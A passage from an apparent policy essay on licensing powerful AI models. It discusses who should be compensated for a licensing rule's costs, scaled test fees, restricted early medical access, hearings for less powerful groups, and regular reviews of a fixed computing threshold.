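Compensation is the simplest repair, but it shouldn't go to everyone who loses. Arneson's unpopular sect loses members because people freely leave it, and a start-up whose model nobody wants has no better claim to compensation. The case is strongest when the rule itself causes the loss and the people who bear it didn't create the danger. The health ministry meets both conditions, but a start-up facing the test fee meets only the first, so it might just get a lower fee. If the fee were 0.2% of revenue, a developer that takes in $10 billion a year would still pay the full $20 million, but a start-up that takes in $10 million would pay $20,000. Taxpayers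 would have to cover almost the whole cost of the start-up's test, which would preserve competition but also subsidize a company that may be building something dangerous.

Money is little use to patients who die during the delay, and early access to the model would help them more. The licensing office could test a restricted medical version first and let clinics use it after ten weeks, through a service that keeps the weights secure. In the poorer country, deaths from the delay would then fall from 5,000 to about 1,000. If early access didn't weaken the protection against catastrophe, the licence would save a net 1,000 lives there, and the ministry would have a reason to support it.

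Under shared access, the ministry would depend on a foreign company that could raise its prices or withdraw the service, a risk poorer countries know well. The licence could require the company to guarantee a price for ten years. The office could also let the ministry run a copy on its own computers once the ministry had shown it could protect the weights from theft.

All the parties with little power over the rule would benefit from a say in it, but they need more than a seat at a meeting. Lowry describes Kymlicka's worry that public debate follows the speech habits of the people who have always dominated it, so others may speak and still not be understood. If officials discuss the computing limit only in terms of probabilities, they will learn little from a mother who can describe exactly how a program took away her benefits. The office could pay independent experts to work for her group,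 and could hold some hearings on the group's terms.

The wrongly accused families might use their influence to ask that a third of the inspectors check smaller programs that decide on benefits, jobs and loans. This resembles Patten's example of a town that builds a skateboard park and then does its best to provide comparable facilities for people who prefer skating or swimming.

The community that values kinship with machines might ask for its own council, rather than the company, to have the power to shut down its system. People could still stop a dangerous system, but the company would no longer be the only body the law trusts to do so. The office would have to be sure that the council would act in an emergency, just as it should be sure that a company would.

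People who can test a model should determine whether it can design a virus. These groups should not vote on that question, but they should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, what the office checks and who pays. Large developers will want a say too, and they can send more lawyers than anyone else, so the office should publish what each group asked for and what it got.

Review dates are particularly important for a rule with a fixed computing limit, because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $18 million in six years. A limit meant for a few giant companies would then apply to many small ones. A review could raise the limit, or replace it with a better measure of danger if researchers had found one.

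Legislators could make the licence requirement expire unless they renewed it, but a deadlocked parliament might then end it by accident. It would be safer to keep the rule in force and require an annual public review, with figures on waiting times, costs and the faults found in testing. The reviewers should be careful about loosening the rule, since nobody can recall stolen copies of a dangerous model, but they should also count the patients who die while a harmless model is waiting for a licence.
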